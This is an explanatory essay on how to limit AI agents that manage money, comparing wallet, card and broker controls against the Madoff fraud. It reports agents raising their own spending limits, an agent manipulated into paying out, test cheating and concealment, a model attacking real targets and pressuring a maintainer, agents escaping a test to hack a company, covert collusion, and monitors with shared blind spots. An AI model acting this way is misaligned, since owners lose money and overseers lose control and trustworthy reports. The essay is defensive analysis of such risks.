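*Using MCP with Web3*, a Google Cloud guide (Delaroche, 2025), describes two versions of this arrangement. In the version meant for ordinary users, a company runs the agent and looks after the agent's own key. The owner sends an allowance, say $2,000, to the agent's address. The agent then picks something to buy, writes the transaction, signs it with the key and sends it to the blockchain, without needing anyone else's approval.

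The only firm limit is that the agent can't spend more than the owner has sent, so it could send the whole $2,000 allowance to a stranger. Delaroche points out that the company running the agent becomes a custodian of the allowance, so a hacker who breaks into its servers might take many customers' money at once.

In the other version, the owner runs the agent on a personal computer and gives it the key to a crypto address, so the agent can move everything held there. If the owner asks it to swap $500 for a token called UNI, it might sell UNI instead, buy the wrong token or accept a bad price. Delaroche says most software for connecting agents to crypto supports only this version, because the early users are mainly developers. Delaroche recommends it only for tests.

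An owner can tell the agent to spend no more than $200 a week, but that instruction does not restrict what the key can sign. In the guide to its service for agents, Chainlink, which supplies data to blockchains, suggests that agents add a rule to their procedures to use only the functions the service offers. But it warns that the service does not yet stop them from making other transactions from their wallets.

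### A service signs within a policy

Coinbase, a US crypto exchange, launched Agentic Wallets in February 2026. *Introducing Agentic Wallets* (Reppel and Nickerson, 2026) explains that the wallets' keys stay in sealed-off parts of Coinbase's computers, where the AI model can't read them. The owner can cap the size of each transaction and the total for each session.

On Friday the agent chooses an asset and asks Coinbase to make the $200 purchase. According to Coinbase's *Agentic Wallet CLI*, the company applies the caps before any transaction, blocks high-risk ones and screens transfers against US sanctions lists. If the request passes, Coinbase signs the transaction and sends it to the blockchain.

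If the model never sees the key, the agent can't copy it, so an owner who stops trusting the agent can disconnect it without moving everything to a new address. But hiding the key doesn't block bad requests while the agent is connected. Protection against those depends on how good the policy is.

Coinbase describes these wallets as "self-custody", though the keys stay in its infrastructure. The term may be fair if Coinbase's staff can't use a key sealed in this way, but the owner still depends on Coinbase to keep the key safe, apply the caps and sign when asked.

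Circle, which issues the dollar-backed crypto token USDC, offers a more detailed policy. An owner can cap each transfer and the daily, weekly and monthly totals. If the owner sets no limit, the wallet can move only 100 USDC a month (about $100), so the $200 purchase would fail. The owner can also allow or block specific recipients and smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain). Circle recommends a list of approved contracts as well as caps, because the caps apply only to USDC and its euro equivalent and do not restrict which contracts the agent uses.

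Someone who holds USDC can give another address standing permission to take some of it, rather like a direct debit. Circle counts each new permission towards its policy's caps at the full amount, but an owner could easily miss that a new policy does not cancel old permissions. If the wallet let an address take 5,000 USDC last month and the owner now sets a cap of $200 a day, that address can still take the 5,000 tomorrow, because it doesn't need Circle's signature.

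MetaMask, a crypto wallet, limits the total value that can leave an AI agent's wallet in any 24 hours. It estimates each transaction's value by simulating the transaction before signing it. Swaps count too, so exchanging $10 of USDC for ether and then the ether for another token uses $20 of the limit. According to MetaMask's *Outflow policy*, some transactions can't be simulated, and the total does not yet include certain signed permissions.

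These limits apply only when MetaMask's servers hold the key. According to MetaMask's *Architecture*, owners can instead supply the key themselves, which gives them more control over where it is kept.

A smart contract can also enforce a policy. Polygon's *Agentic Wallets* describes wallets that are themselves smart contracts. An agent gets a session with fixed permissions, a spending limit (for example, $50 of USDC) and an end time, but it never receives the private key.

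### Card payments by agents

Card networks use similar controls for ordinary purchases. Suppose an agent is told to buy a plane ticket for less than $300. Visa issues a token specific to that agent, which is used in place of the card number. The owner approves the instruction with a passkey, a login credential stored on a phone or computer, and the agent enters the payment details at the airline's checkout. According to PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers*, the owner's dollar limits and permitted types of merchant go directly into Visa's network. The network can therefore refuse a $900 charge even if the agent misreads its instructions.

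The card issuer pays the airline and records the charge on a statement the owner can check. In June 2026 Visa and OpenAI announced that they were connecting Visa's payment tools to OpenAI's agents. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reports that Visa will handle fraud detection, refunds and chargebacks, which reverse disputed payments. Mastercard is working on purchases by businesses, such as advertising that an agent buys for a coffee shop (Fortune, 2026).

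Robinhood, an American broker, gives a customer's agent its own virtual credit card. Robinhood (2026) says that only the customer controls the card's spending limit, and that the customer can choose to approve each purchase.

Card payments have an advantage over crypto because they allow chargebacks, while crypto payments are hard to reverse. MetaMask partly makes up for this by covering losses of up to $10,000 a month on eligible transactions that it had judged safe.

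### The agent can trade but not withdraw

Robinhood also opened share trading to customers' own agents on 27 May 2026. The customer puts money into a separate account, and the agent can trade only there. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists commands for looking up balances and prices and for previewing, placing and cancelling orders, but none for withdrawing money or transferring shares.

On Friday the agent picks a company and orders $200 of its shares. Robinhood carries out the order, holds the shares, records the customer as their owner and sends a notification. The agent is much like an adviser who has discretionary authority but no custody. The customer still relies on Robinhood's records, because Robinhood is both the broker and the custodian.

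A missing command is a strong limit because the agent cannot get around it by persuasion. But Robinhood can add commands, and has said it will. The list of commands also covers only the agent's connection to Robinhood. If the agent can also operate the customer's web browser, it might be able to log in as the customer and withdraw money.

The agent can see much more than it can trade. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* says a connected agent can read the balances, positions and transactions in all the customer's Robinhood accounts. It can also trade without confirmation if the customer has told it to. A later Robinhood product page, *Put institutional power to work*, says approvals are on by default.

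Customers had opened more than 70,000 of these accounts by early July, according to The Information, or about one for every 400 Robinhood customers. The service covered only shares at first. Finder reports that agents can now trade crypto too, except in some states such as New York.

In June 2026 Coinbase launched an exchange account that lets AI agents pay for services as well as trade, within spending limits that the customer sets, according to SiliconANGLE's *Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money* (2026). A customer who assumes that an exchange account is only for trading could give an agent more power than intended.

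### The agent drafts and a person signs

Delaroche considers this arrangement fundamentally safer for most uses. He built an example in which an agent running Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model writes a transaction and passes it unsigned to the owner's MetaMask wallet. The wallet shows what the transaction will do, and the owner signs it or declines. Delaroche says software that already prepares and signs transactions needs only a small change to work this way, which is to return the transaction without signing it.

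Ledger makes small devices that store a private key and have their own screens. Its documentation gives an example nearly the same as the Friday purchase, in which an agent swaps $200 of USDC for bitcoin each week. The agent drafts the swap and adds it to a queue. The device signs the swap, and the money moves, only after the owner checks the details on its screen and confirms.

Ledger released a set of these tools in July 2026, according to The Block's *Ledger unveils hardware-backed Agent Stack to prevent rogue AI transactions* (2026). Ledger argues in *Don’t Give the Agent the Keys* (2026) that owners shouldn't approve important transactions on a phone or laptop, where malware might be running. Ledger sells the alternative, but its argument is sound because an owner needs to read the amount and destination on a screen that the agent can't alter.

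The owner also needs to know the correct destination address. Someone who compares the address on a Ledger device with one the agent supplied could repeat the mistake of Peregrine's examiners, who wrote to a false address for the firm's bank.

Having a person sign everything is slow, and a person who has to approve 30 drafts a day will probably stop reading them. Some services therefore ask for approval only for large payments. Lightspark, a payments company, can carry out an agent's smaller payments immediately and hold those above a threshold until someone approves them. Ledger plans a similar system, in which the owner sets rules on the device for what the agent can do alone.

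A threshold for approving individual payments needs a cap on total spending as well. If payments under $500 go through automatically, an agent can make ten payments of $499 and spend $4,990 without anyone's approval. Lightspark's policies also include spending limits.

### Who can change the limits

A spending limit does little good if the agent can raise it. Circle emails a code to the owner whenever someone sets a rule, and the change takes effect only after someone enters the code. This works if only the owner can read the email, but many people give agents access to their inboxes, and those agents can enter the code themselves. *AI Agents Raised Crypto Spending Limits in Controlled Tests* (Jones, 2026) reports that researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale found agents could do this.

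MetaMask's *Trading modes* explains that the owner must separately approve raising the 24-hour limit or switching to a mode without one. Switching back to the stricter mode takes effect immediately. This is sensible, because an owner who is worried about an agent should be able to restrict it without delay. MetaMask sends the approval request to its phone app or by email, depending on how the owner signed in. The app is safer if the owner's agent can read email.

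Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, plans to give each agent a smaller wallet within the owner's main one. The owner will set the most that each agent can spend.

| Limit | Who or what enforces it | Who can loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence in the agent's instructions | Only the model | Anyone who can persuade the agent to ignore it |
| The allowance at the agent's own address | The blockchain | The owner, by sending more |
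| Circle's caps and address lists | Circle | Anyone who can use the wallet and read the emailed code |
| MetaMask's 24-hour limit | MetaMask | Anyone who can answer the approval request |
| The limit on Robinhood's virtual card | Robinhood | The customer |
| The commands for Robinhood's trading account | Robinhood | Robinhood |
| Confirmation on a Ledger device | The device | Nobody remotely, but anyone with the unlocked device can confirm |

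### What an agent can lose through transfers

Suppose an agent manages a $50,000 account, and the service that signs its transfers allows at most $1,000 a day. The owner checks the account once a week. If the agent starts sending money to a thief just after a check, it can send at most $7,000, or 14% of the account, before the next one.

The largest possible loss is the daily limit multiplied by the number of days between checks, up to the whole balance. A daily check would reduce it to $1,000, a check every 30 days would raise it to $30,000, and an owner who waited 50 days could lose the whole balance.

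The amount an agent can send between the owner's checks also depends on when the limit resets. If a $1,000 daily limit resets at midnight and the owner checks at noon every Monday, the agent can send $1,000 on Monday afternoon, $1,000 a day from Tuesday to Sunday, and another $1,000 the following Monday morning, for a total of $8,000. A limit on any 24-hour period, like MetaMask's, keeps the maximum at $7,000.

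These figures also assume that every transfer counts towards the limit, that the agent can't raise that limit, and that the owner acts as soon as the check reveals a problem. An old permission like those Circle's policy leaves in place could allow transfers that don't count towards the limit, and the owner could then lose far more than $7,000.

### What an agent can lose through trading

Now suppose the agent can't make transfers but loses 2% of the account on each trade. It might spend the whole $50,000 on shares at $100 each when they are worth only $98, which leaves $49,000 of shares. It might then sell them for 2% less than they are worth, which leaves $48,020 in cash. After *n* trades, the account holds $50,000 × 0.98ⁿ.

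| Trades | Share of the account left | Value left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | $49,000 |
| 10 | 82% | $40,900 |
| 35 | 49% | $24,700 |
| 100 | 13% | $6,600 |

An agent that makes seven trades a day makes 35 in a five-day trading week. An owner who checks weekly would find about $25,300 missing, more than three times the maximum loss from transfers in the earlier example, even though the agent has withdrawn nothing and the broker's records are accurate.

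The missing money went to the people on the other side of the trades. They may be strangers who happened to trade with an agent that trades badly, but a thief who can influence what the agent buys can also be the seller. If the account holds $50,000 and the agent pays all of it for the thief's worthless token, the thief empties the account in one trade. Barring withdrawals stops the agent from sending money out for nothing, but the agent still chooses what to buy and can spend the money on something worthless.

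Restricting the agent to heavily traded shares makes this kind of theft much harder, because many other sellers compete to offer a better price. The restriction doesn't stop the agent from losing money through frequent bad trades.

A price limit reduces the loss on each trade because the broker or signing service rejects any trade priced too far from the market. With a limit of 0.5%, 35 trades of the whole account lose at most about 16% through bad prices and leave at least $41,900, before any change in the market.

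The owner or the service has to set this limit. Delaroche gives the example of an agent that gets the slippage wrong, meaning how much worse than the quoted price a trade can be. An agent that chooses its own slippage could accept a price 50% worse than the quoted one. The service also needs a market price it can trust, because a thief can create a false price for an obscure token by trading it back and forth between two addresses.

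A cap on the total value traded limits the losses from repeated trades. MetaMask counts swaps towards its 24-hour limit, so an agent with a $1,000 limit that lost 2% on every swap would lose at most $20 a day this way. The cap would also stop an agent from selling everything quickly in a crash, unless the owner approved the extra trades.

Simultaneous exchange deals with the risk of paying and getting nothing back. Delivery versus payment works this way for shares, and a smart contract can do the same for tokens by making the payment and the delivery a single transaction.

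MetaMask applies the same idea to the permission to take tokens, which trades often need. On blockchains that support it, MetaMask combines this permission with the trade so that nobody can exploit the permission in between. On others, it carries out the two steps separately.

An owner needs both a price limit and simultaneous exchange, but even both together don't ensure that the investment is good. Robinhood warns customers that they could lose their entire investment through agentic trading, and it holds them responsible for the trades their agents place.

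## Whether AI agents should hold the assets they manage

AI agents have already lost money they controlled, though the well-documented cases are few and mostly involve crypto. Nik Pash built an agent named Lobstar Wilde to turn $50,000 into $1 million, according to Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026). In February 2026 the agent gave all its LOBSTAR, a crypto token, to a stranger on the social network X who had asked for 4 SOL, another crypto asset. The 4 SOL were worth about 52,439 LOBSTAR, but the agent sent about 52.4 million.

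OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) estimates the loss at $441,000, while Sikder's *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* (2026) estimates it at roughly $250,000. The stranger who received the tokens sold some of them for about $40,000. The agent had held about 5% of all LOBSTAR, and selling that much at once would probably have pushed the price down.

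BlockEden.xyz's *The Lobstar Wilde Incident* (2026) reports two explanations. Some analysts blamed a decimal error. Pash said that the agent had crashed, lost its conversation record and failed to account for some tokens it already owned, so it misjudged its balance when it tried to make a small donation. In either case, a service that refused any transfer above $1,000 would have stopped the payment.

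In November 2024 the organisers of a contest gave another agent, Freysa, a pot of money and told it never to pay the money out. Contestants paid to send it messages, and after several hundred attempts one of them persuaded it to hand over about $47,000. The organisers intended the money to be won, but an owner who relied on the same kind of instruction to keep their money safe would have lost it too.

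These cases don't show how often agents lose money, because nobody knows how many agents control money. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, has compiled a wider collection with the same limitation. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both went beyond its task and deceived someone about it.

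### What tests show about agents' honesty

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) says this caused no real-world harm.

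Nine of 43 runs is 21%, but ordinary users should not expect that rate, because the model had access to the open internet and its usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes such test conditions as deliberately permissive.

Researchers at AISI then re-created the exercise to find out why the model had behaved this way. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

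The model's behavior is evidence against relying on an agent's explanations. An owner who reads the stated reason for each payment might approve one that the same agent, if asked, would call harmful. The behavior is not evidence that agents will embezzle, because the model was trying to finish its task, not to enrich itself.

AISI had found a more common kind of dishonesty in separate tests it reported in July. All the models it checked sometimes took shortcuts that the rules banned, and most would not admit it afterwards, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of its 475 runs and Anthropic's Claude 4.7 Opus in 9.1%. When a user challenged the models, they called the cheating wrong less than half the time, CyberScoop reports. More capable models did not cheat more, and the researchers thought differences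 in training mattered instead.

Some newer models do much better. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary to finish the task. One agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

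The table combines figures from Gray Swan and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the same test. The last column is calculated by assuming that every run has the same, independent chance of cheating.

| Model | Runs in which it cheated | Chance of cheating at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
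| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 34% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 57% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 87% |
| SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | Over 99% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | Over 99% |

The choice of model clearly matters, but an average cheating rate can hide differences between tasks. A rate of about 4% could mean that a model cheats in one run out of 25 whatever the task, or that it cheats every time in one scenario and never in the other 24. In the second case, only owners whose tasks resembled the bad scenario would have a dishonest agent.

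None of these tests gave an agent control of a client's savings to see whether it would steal them. They bear more directly on false reporting. Madoff said that his fraud began when he could not produce the returns his clients expected. An agent told to earn 8% a year may be in a similar position, and if it also writes the report, it can more easily change the reported return than earn it. An agent that tampers with its score in a test is doing something very similar to falsifying that report.

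It is still uncertain how far small-scale cheating predicts serious misconduct. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes the view that it does in its headline. InternetUA mentions some support for this view, an Anthropic study from August in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to behave worse. But a model that cuts corners on a storage task may still take more care with a bank transfer.

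Good results are hard to interpret too, because models can often tell when they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model's internal workings suggested that it treated the situation as a test and let that affect a choice. The paper criticizes Anthropic for giving little idea of whether this made the model behave better or worse. An agent might behave well because it detects a test, or, as in the AISI exercise, behave badly because it decides that no real person will be hurt.

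### The case for keeping assets away from agents

When an agent holds the assets, one mistake or one successful manipulation is enough to lose them. An independent custodian can catch some of these errors before the money moves, if it checks the payment instead of signing whatever the agent sends.

The custodian also produces a record that the agent did not write. How much this record helps the owner depends on the asset. The owner of a crypto address can look up the balance on the blockchain, so an agent can't easily lie about it. For shares or cash, the owner has no public ledger to check, and would be in much the same position as Madoff's clients if the agent both held the assets and wrote the statements.

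Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, argue that crypto also creates kinds of harm that do not arise when agents have access to ordinary money. They call three of these autonomy, anonymity and automaticity, which correspond to features of crypto. Anyone can create an address without asking a bank, the address need not carry a name, and a smart contract can make a payment without anyone approving it at the time.

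An AI agent with its owner's cryptocurrency key could move the coins to a new address that only the agent could use. If the owner noticed and shut the agent down, the key to that address might be lost too, and then nobody could recover the coins. With a card payment, the owner could at least ask the bank to reverse the charge.

Marino and Juels make their case in a position paper and describe the evidence as early. Their argument mainly concerns what an agent can do with a key or a smart contract, so it gives much less reason to stop an agent from placing orders through a broker that holds the shares.

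An agent also can't be punished for stealing from clients the way a human manager can, because it has no savings, licence or freedom to lose. The people and companies responsible for the agent can still pay damages or go to prison, but that threat may not influence what the agent does in the moment. It works mostly by giving those people a reason to restrict the agent beforehand.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, makes a more general argument in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026), one that does not depend on agents being malicious. He wants companies to treat AI models as they treat powerful employees, who can make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control. Companies limit what such employees can access and record what they do. Nadella would "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it", so that the controls on a model are outside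 the model.

One of Nadella's principles is that no single model should control both a system's behaviour and the evidence needed to judge it. Madoff's firm broke this principle, though Nadella was not writing about custody. Constantin (2026), in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, reports Nadella's further view that a company using a model remains responsible even if the model's provider has given assurances.

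Microsoft sells much of the software that companies would use to control models, so Nadella has a commercial interest in this advice. It is still good advice, because the limits work whether the danger comes from a bug, a hacker or the model itself, and an owner can set them without first working out which is most likely.

### The case for letting agents hold assets

Some payments are too small to justify a custodian. If an agent buys 2,000 weather readings at one cent each, the data costs $20, but a custodian's fee of 25 cents per payment would add $500. Nobody would want to approve each payment either. It makes sense to give this agent $20 and let it spend the money.

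But the agent needs only $20 for this. The case for letting it hold small sums is strong, but it doesn't support giving it the owner's savings as well.

The next argument for letting agents hold assets is speed. If the price of an asset collapses at three in the morning, an agent can sell at once, while an owner who has to approve the sale is asleep. This is a good objection to human approval but a weaker one to separate custody, because a custodian's software can check a sale against fixed rules and sign it automatically. The remaining delay hardly matters to someone saving for retirement, though it may matter to firms that compete to trade in fractions of a second.

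Custodians also cost money and concentrate risk. If a million people each keep $1,000 with the same signing service, a thief who breaks into it could steal $1 billion. If each owner's agent holds its own key on a different computer, the thief may have to break into a million computers to steal as much.

That advantage disappears if the computers share a weakness. A million agents running the same model may all respond to the same malicious message, and an attacker could send it to all of them in an afternoon. Home computers are also usually less secure than a specialist custodian's. Owners can reduce the concentration of assets by spreading them among several custodians, at some extra cost.

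A better argument for letting agents hold assets is that code can enforce limits. A smart contract can cap withdrawals at $50 a day without relying on a custodian's staff, office or goodwill. Unlike a bank manager, it also has no client relationship to protect.

A contract that limits an AI agent's spending can serve as a different kind of custodian. If an agent can spend $50 a day from a contract holding $50,000, the agent decides what to buy but does not control the $50,000. This is the same separation that an adviser and a bank provide, as long as the agent can't change the contract.

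Limits written in code also have gaps. A smart contract can check a payment's amount and address, but not whether the purchase is worthwhile. It may also contain a bug that a capable agent could find. In July 2026, according to InternetUA, OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find the answers to a cybersecurity test. Those agents were not handling money, but an owner should choose limits that still work when an agent tries to get around them.

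### How far the Madoff comparison holds

Madoff wanted to keep his clients' money and his reputation. As far as anyone knows, current agents do not want money for themselves, so his motive is a weak basis for comparison. But an agent can cause the same loss without wanting anything, as Lobstar Wilde did.

A dishonest adviser could also instruct an agent to send client money to an address the adviser secretly controls, then blame a malfunction. Investigators would have trouble disproving this because agents do malfunction, whereas Madoff could not have told the court that his computer had invented the trades by itself. An independent custodian's record of who changed the agent's instructions or permissions, and when, would help settle such a dispute.

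The threat of punishment does not clearly separate human managers from AI agents. Madoff risked dying in prison, and that did not stop him. An agent has nothing similar to fear, but its developer can retrain it and its owner can shut it down, both without a criminal trial. The threat of paying for losses can also influence firms, as the European rules on custodians assume, so liability should make a company that rents out agents to manage savings more careful.

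AI agents can empty an account in seconds, which makes them more dangerous than Madoff in one respect. His fraud lasted for decades, so a single competent check at almost any time would have saved later investors. A yearly surprise examination would find a loss caused by an agent, but usually months too late, so most of the protection has to come from checks made before a transfer.

One agent can also make the same mistake in many accounts at once. If a company uses one model to manage $5,000 for each of 10,000 customers, a faulty update could put all $50 million at risk. Ten thousand human advisers would rarely all make the same mistake at the same time.

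A program can compare every client's holdings with the custodian's figures each night, whereas an accountant might sample 60 accounts once a year. A nightly comparison would have exposed BLMIS on the first night, as long as the figures came from DTC and the list of clients was complete.

Madoff's false records were full of mistakes. An AI agent could produce thousands of false statements that agreed with one another and with the day's market prices, so inspecting statements for errors would catch fewer frauds. Asking the custodian what it holds would still work as well as ever, because forged statements don't change what is in the account.

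AI agents have one advantage, which is that software can log every instruction and payment, while Madoff could give a spoken order that left no trace. The log is useful only if the agent cannot edit it, which is why Nadella asks for tamper-proof evidence that people can read. The log should record the agent's actions as well as its stated reasons, since Järviniemi and colleagues found that the reasons can be wrong.

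### Who has custody when an adviser uses an agent

The SEC's custody rule has no special provision for AI agents, but its broad definition of custody covers most cases. If an adviser gives an agent a password that allows withdrawals, the adviser has custody, because the agent is not a legal person that could take over the adviser's responsibility.

If the agent can only trade, the adviser has the same trading authority it would have if an employee sent the orders, and that authority does not count as custody. But the adviser has to check what the agent can actually do, since an agent that can use an employee's logged-in browser might also be able to withdraw money.

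Many advisers will rent agents from technology companies rather than build them. A company that stores the keys or passwords on its servers can move the assets too, but the adviser still has custody. If the company actually holds clients' funds or securities and is not a qualified custodian, the adviser has probably broken the custody rule by leaving them there.

Under the SEC's October 2026 crypto proposal, two people would have to authorise each transaction, so an AI agent presumably could not be one of them. An adviser might still meet the proposal's wording by having an agent prepare every transaction and two employees approve each one without checking it, but this would provide very little protection.

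The custody rule does not apply to a person who uses an agent to manage her own savings, because she is not an adviser. But if a company charges her for an agent that chooses her investments, the company may count as an adviser. It would then have custody if its agent could withdraw her money. Regulators and courts have yet to resolve many of these cases, and a company will prefer to say that it only supplies software.

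### Whether another AI can do the checking

A second AI could check the first one's payments much faster and more cheaply than a person could. How well this works depends mostly on whether the two AIs make the same mistakes.

Suppose a managing agent gets 1% of its decisions wrong, and a checking agent normally misses 5% of errors. If the checker's misses are independent of what caused the errors, 0.05% of all decisions are uncaught errors (0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005). If the two agents have the same blind spots, the checker may miss every error, raising that share to as much as 1%, which is 20 times as high.

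Most pairs of agents will be in between. Let *s* be the share of the manager's errors that fall in a blind spot common to both agents, where the checker always misses them. The checker misses 5% of the rest. The share of all decisions that are wrong and that the checker misses is 0.01 × (*s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.05). The table shows the results for 100,000 decisions, of which 1,000 are wrong, with this checker and with a better one that misses only 1% of the errors outside the blind spot.

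| Errors in a common blind spot | Get past the 5% checker | Get past the 1% checker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 10 |
| 10% | 145 | 109 |
| 50% | 525 | 505 |
| All | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If the checker and the agent share no blind spots, the better checker lets through a fifth as many errors as the weaker one. With a 10% overlap, it lets through only about a quarter fewer, and with a 50% overlap the improvement is barely noticeable. An owner should therefore care more about how much the checker differs from the agent than about how capable the checker is.

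Using a model from another company helps, but perhaps less than it seems. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar faults in models from several providers. Companies train their models on much of the same text and with similar methods, so the models probably share some blind spots.

Two different models can also fail together because they rely on the same false information. If the managing agent reports a balance of $50,000 and the checker reviews only that report, the checker may confirm that the sums add up while the account is empty. HSBC made this mistake when it copied Madoff's figures into its own books. A simple program that gets the balance directly from the custodian would be a better check than the most capable model reading the agent's report.

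The manager and the checker might also cooperate against their owner. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents communicated and collaborated covertly before the attack on Hugging Face. This doesn't mean that every pair of agents will collude, but the manager has much less opportunity to persuade or mislead a checker that receives only the amount, the destination and the custodian's records than one that accepts free-form messages.

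Nadella recommends using models to test one another, but warns that a company can end up with "nested black boxes", in which one opaque model monitors another. He proposes putting fixed rules and human controls around the models. For custody, this means ordinary software should enforce transfer limits, and an AI should look for problems that are hard to write as rules.

An AI could run many useful checks on client accounts. It could compare every trade on every statement with the day's market prices, as Bruce Dubinsky did for BLMIS only after it had collapsed. It could also notice that a client's address had changed shortly before a large withdrawal. Such checks could have helped the SEC's examiners, who were overstretched.

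False alarms limit how many cases a checker can send to people for review. In the example of 100,000 decisions, 99,000 are correct. If the checker wrongly flags 1% of these, it raises 990 false alarms. With no common blind spot, it also catches 950 of the 1,000 errors. Someone then has to review 1,940 cases, slightly more than half of them false alarms, and may start approving them without looking.

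An AI could also act as the custodian, deciding which transfers to sign. This would formally separate managing the assets from holding them, but the managing agent could try to talk the custodian into a payment, much as a contestant talked Freysa into one. If the same company ran both, its owner or a hacker could control both. A custodian has to be predictable, and there is little reason to use a language model for a job that is mostly comparing an amount with a limit.

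### A ban, a cap or a separate custodian

A full ban would prevent agents from holding any asset they could send to someone else. They could still recommend payments and trade through a broker that did not let them withdraw. This is the easiest rule to explain, and it would have prevented the Lobstar Wilde loss.

A ban on agents holding assets would also block purchases that do little harm, such as $20 of weather data. It would be hard to enforce on individuals, because anyone can run an agent at home and give it a key. Regulators could enforce it on advisers, whose records they can examine.

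A capped balance lets the agent hold a little money and keeps the rest out of reach. The owner has to cap the refills as well as the balance. If a $100 balance refills whenever it runs out, an agent could spend $100 fifty times in a day and lose $5,000. An adviser also has to add up all its clients' balances, since $100 for each of 2,000 clients puts $200,000 within reach of one faulty agent.

Separate custody with outside verification can protect much larger sums. The agent decides on trades, an unrelated custodian holds the assets and applies transfer limits, and a third party compares the agent's reports with records it must get directly from the custodian. The arrangement costs more than a cap, and it doesn't prevent poor investment decisions.

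| | Full ban | Capped balance | Separate custody with outside verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most the agent can send to a thief | Nothing | The balance plus any refills | Whatever the custodian's limits let through |
| Small, fast payments | No | Yes | Yes, if the custodian's fees are low enough |
| A false report of what the client owns | Still possible, but the holder's records can expose it | Still possible, but the sum is small | The outside check should expose it |
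| Losses from bad trades | Still possible | Possible, up to the cap and refills | Still possible |
| Main weakness | Blocks useful payments | Many small balances can add up | Costs money, and depends on honest outsiders |

A rough calculation shows how high a cap might reasonably be. If separate custody costs an owner $60 a year and would prevent a 2% yearly chance of losing the whole balance, it is worth the cost for balances above $3,000 (60 / 0.02). If the chance is only 0.2%, the threshold rises to $30,000. Nobody has good data on the real chance, and the cost varies, so any particular cap is partly a guess. Someone who could not afford to lose $3,000 might reasonably want more protection than the calculation suggests.

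The calculation also assumes that the same person pays for custody and bears the loss. That is true of someone who gives an agent her own money, and she can reasonably decide to take the risk. But when an adviser gives an agent clients' money, the adviser saves the $60 and the clients risk losing the balance. This gives the adviser a reason to set the cap too high, so a regulator has a better case for requiring separate custody for clients' money than for someone's own $100.
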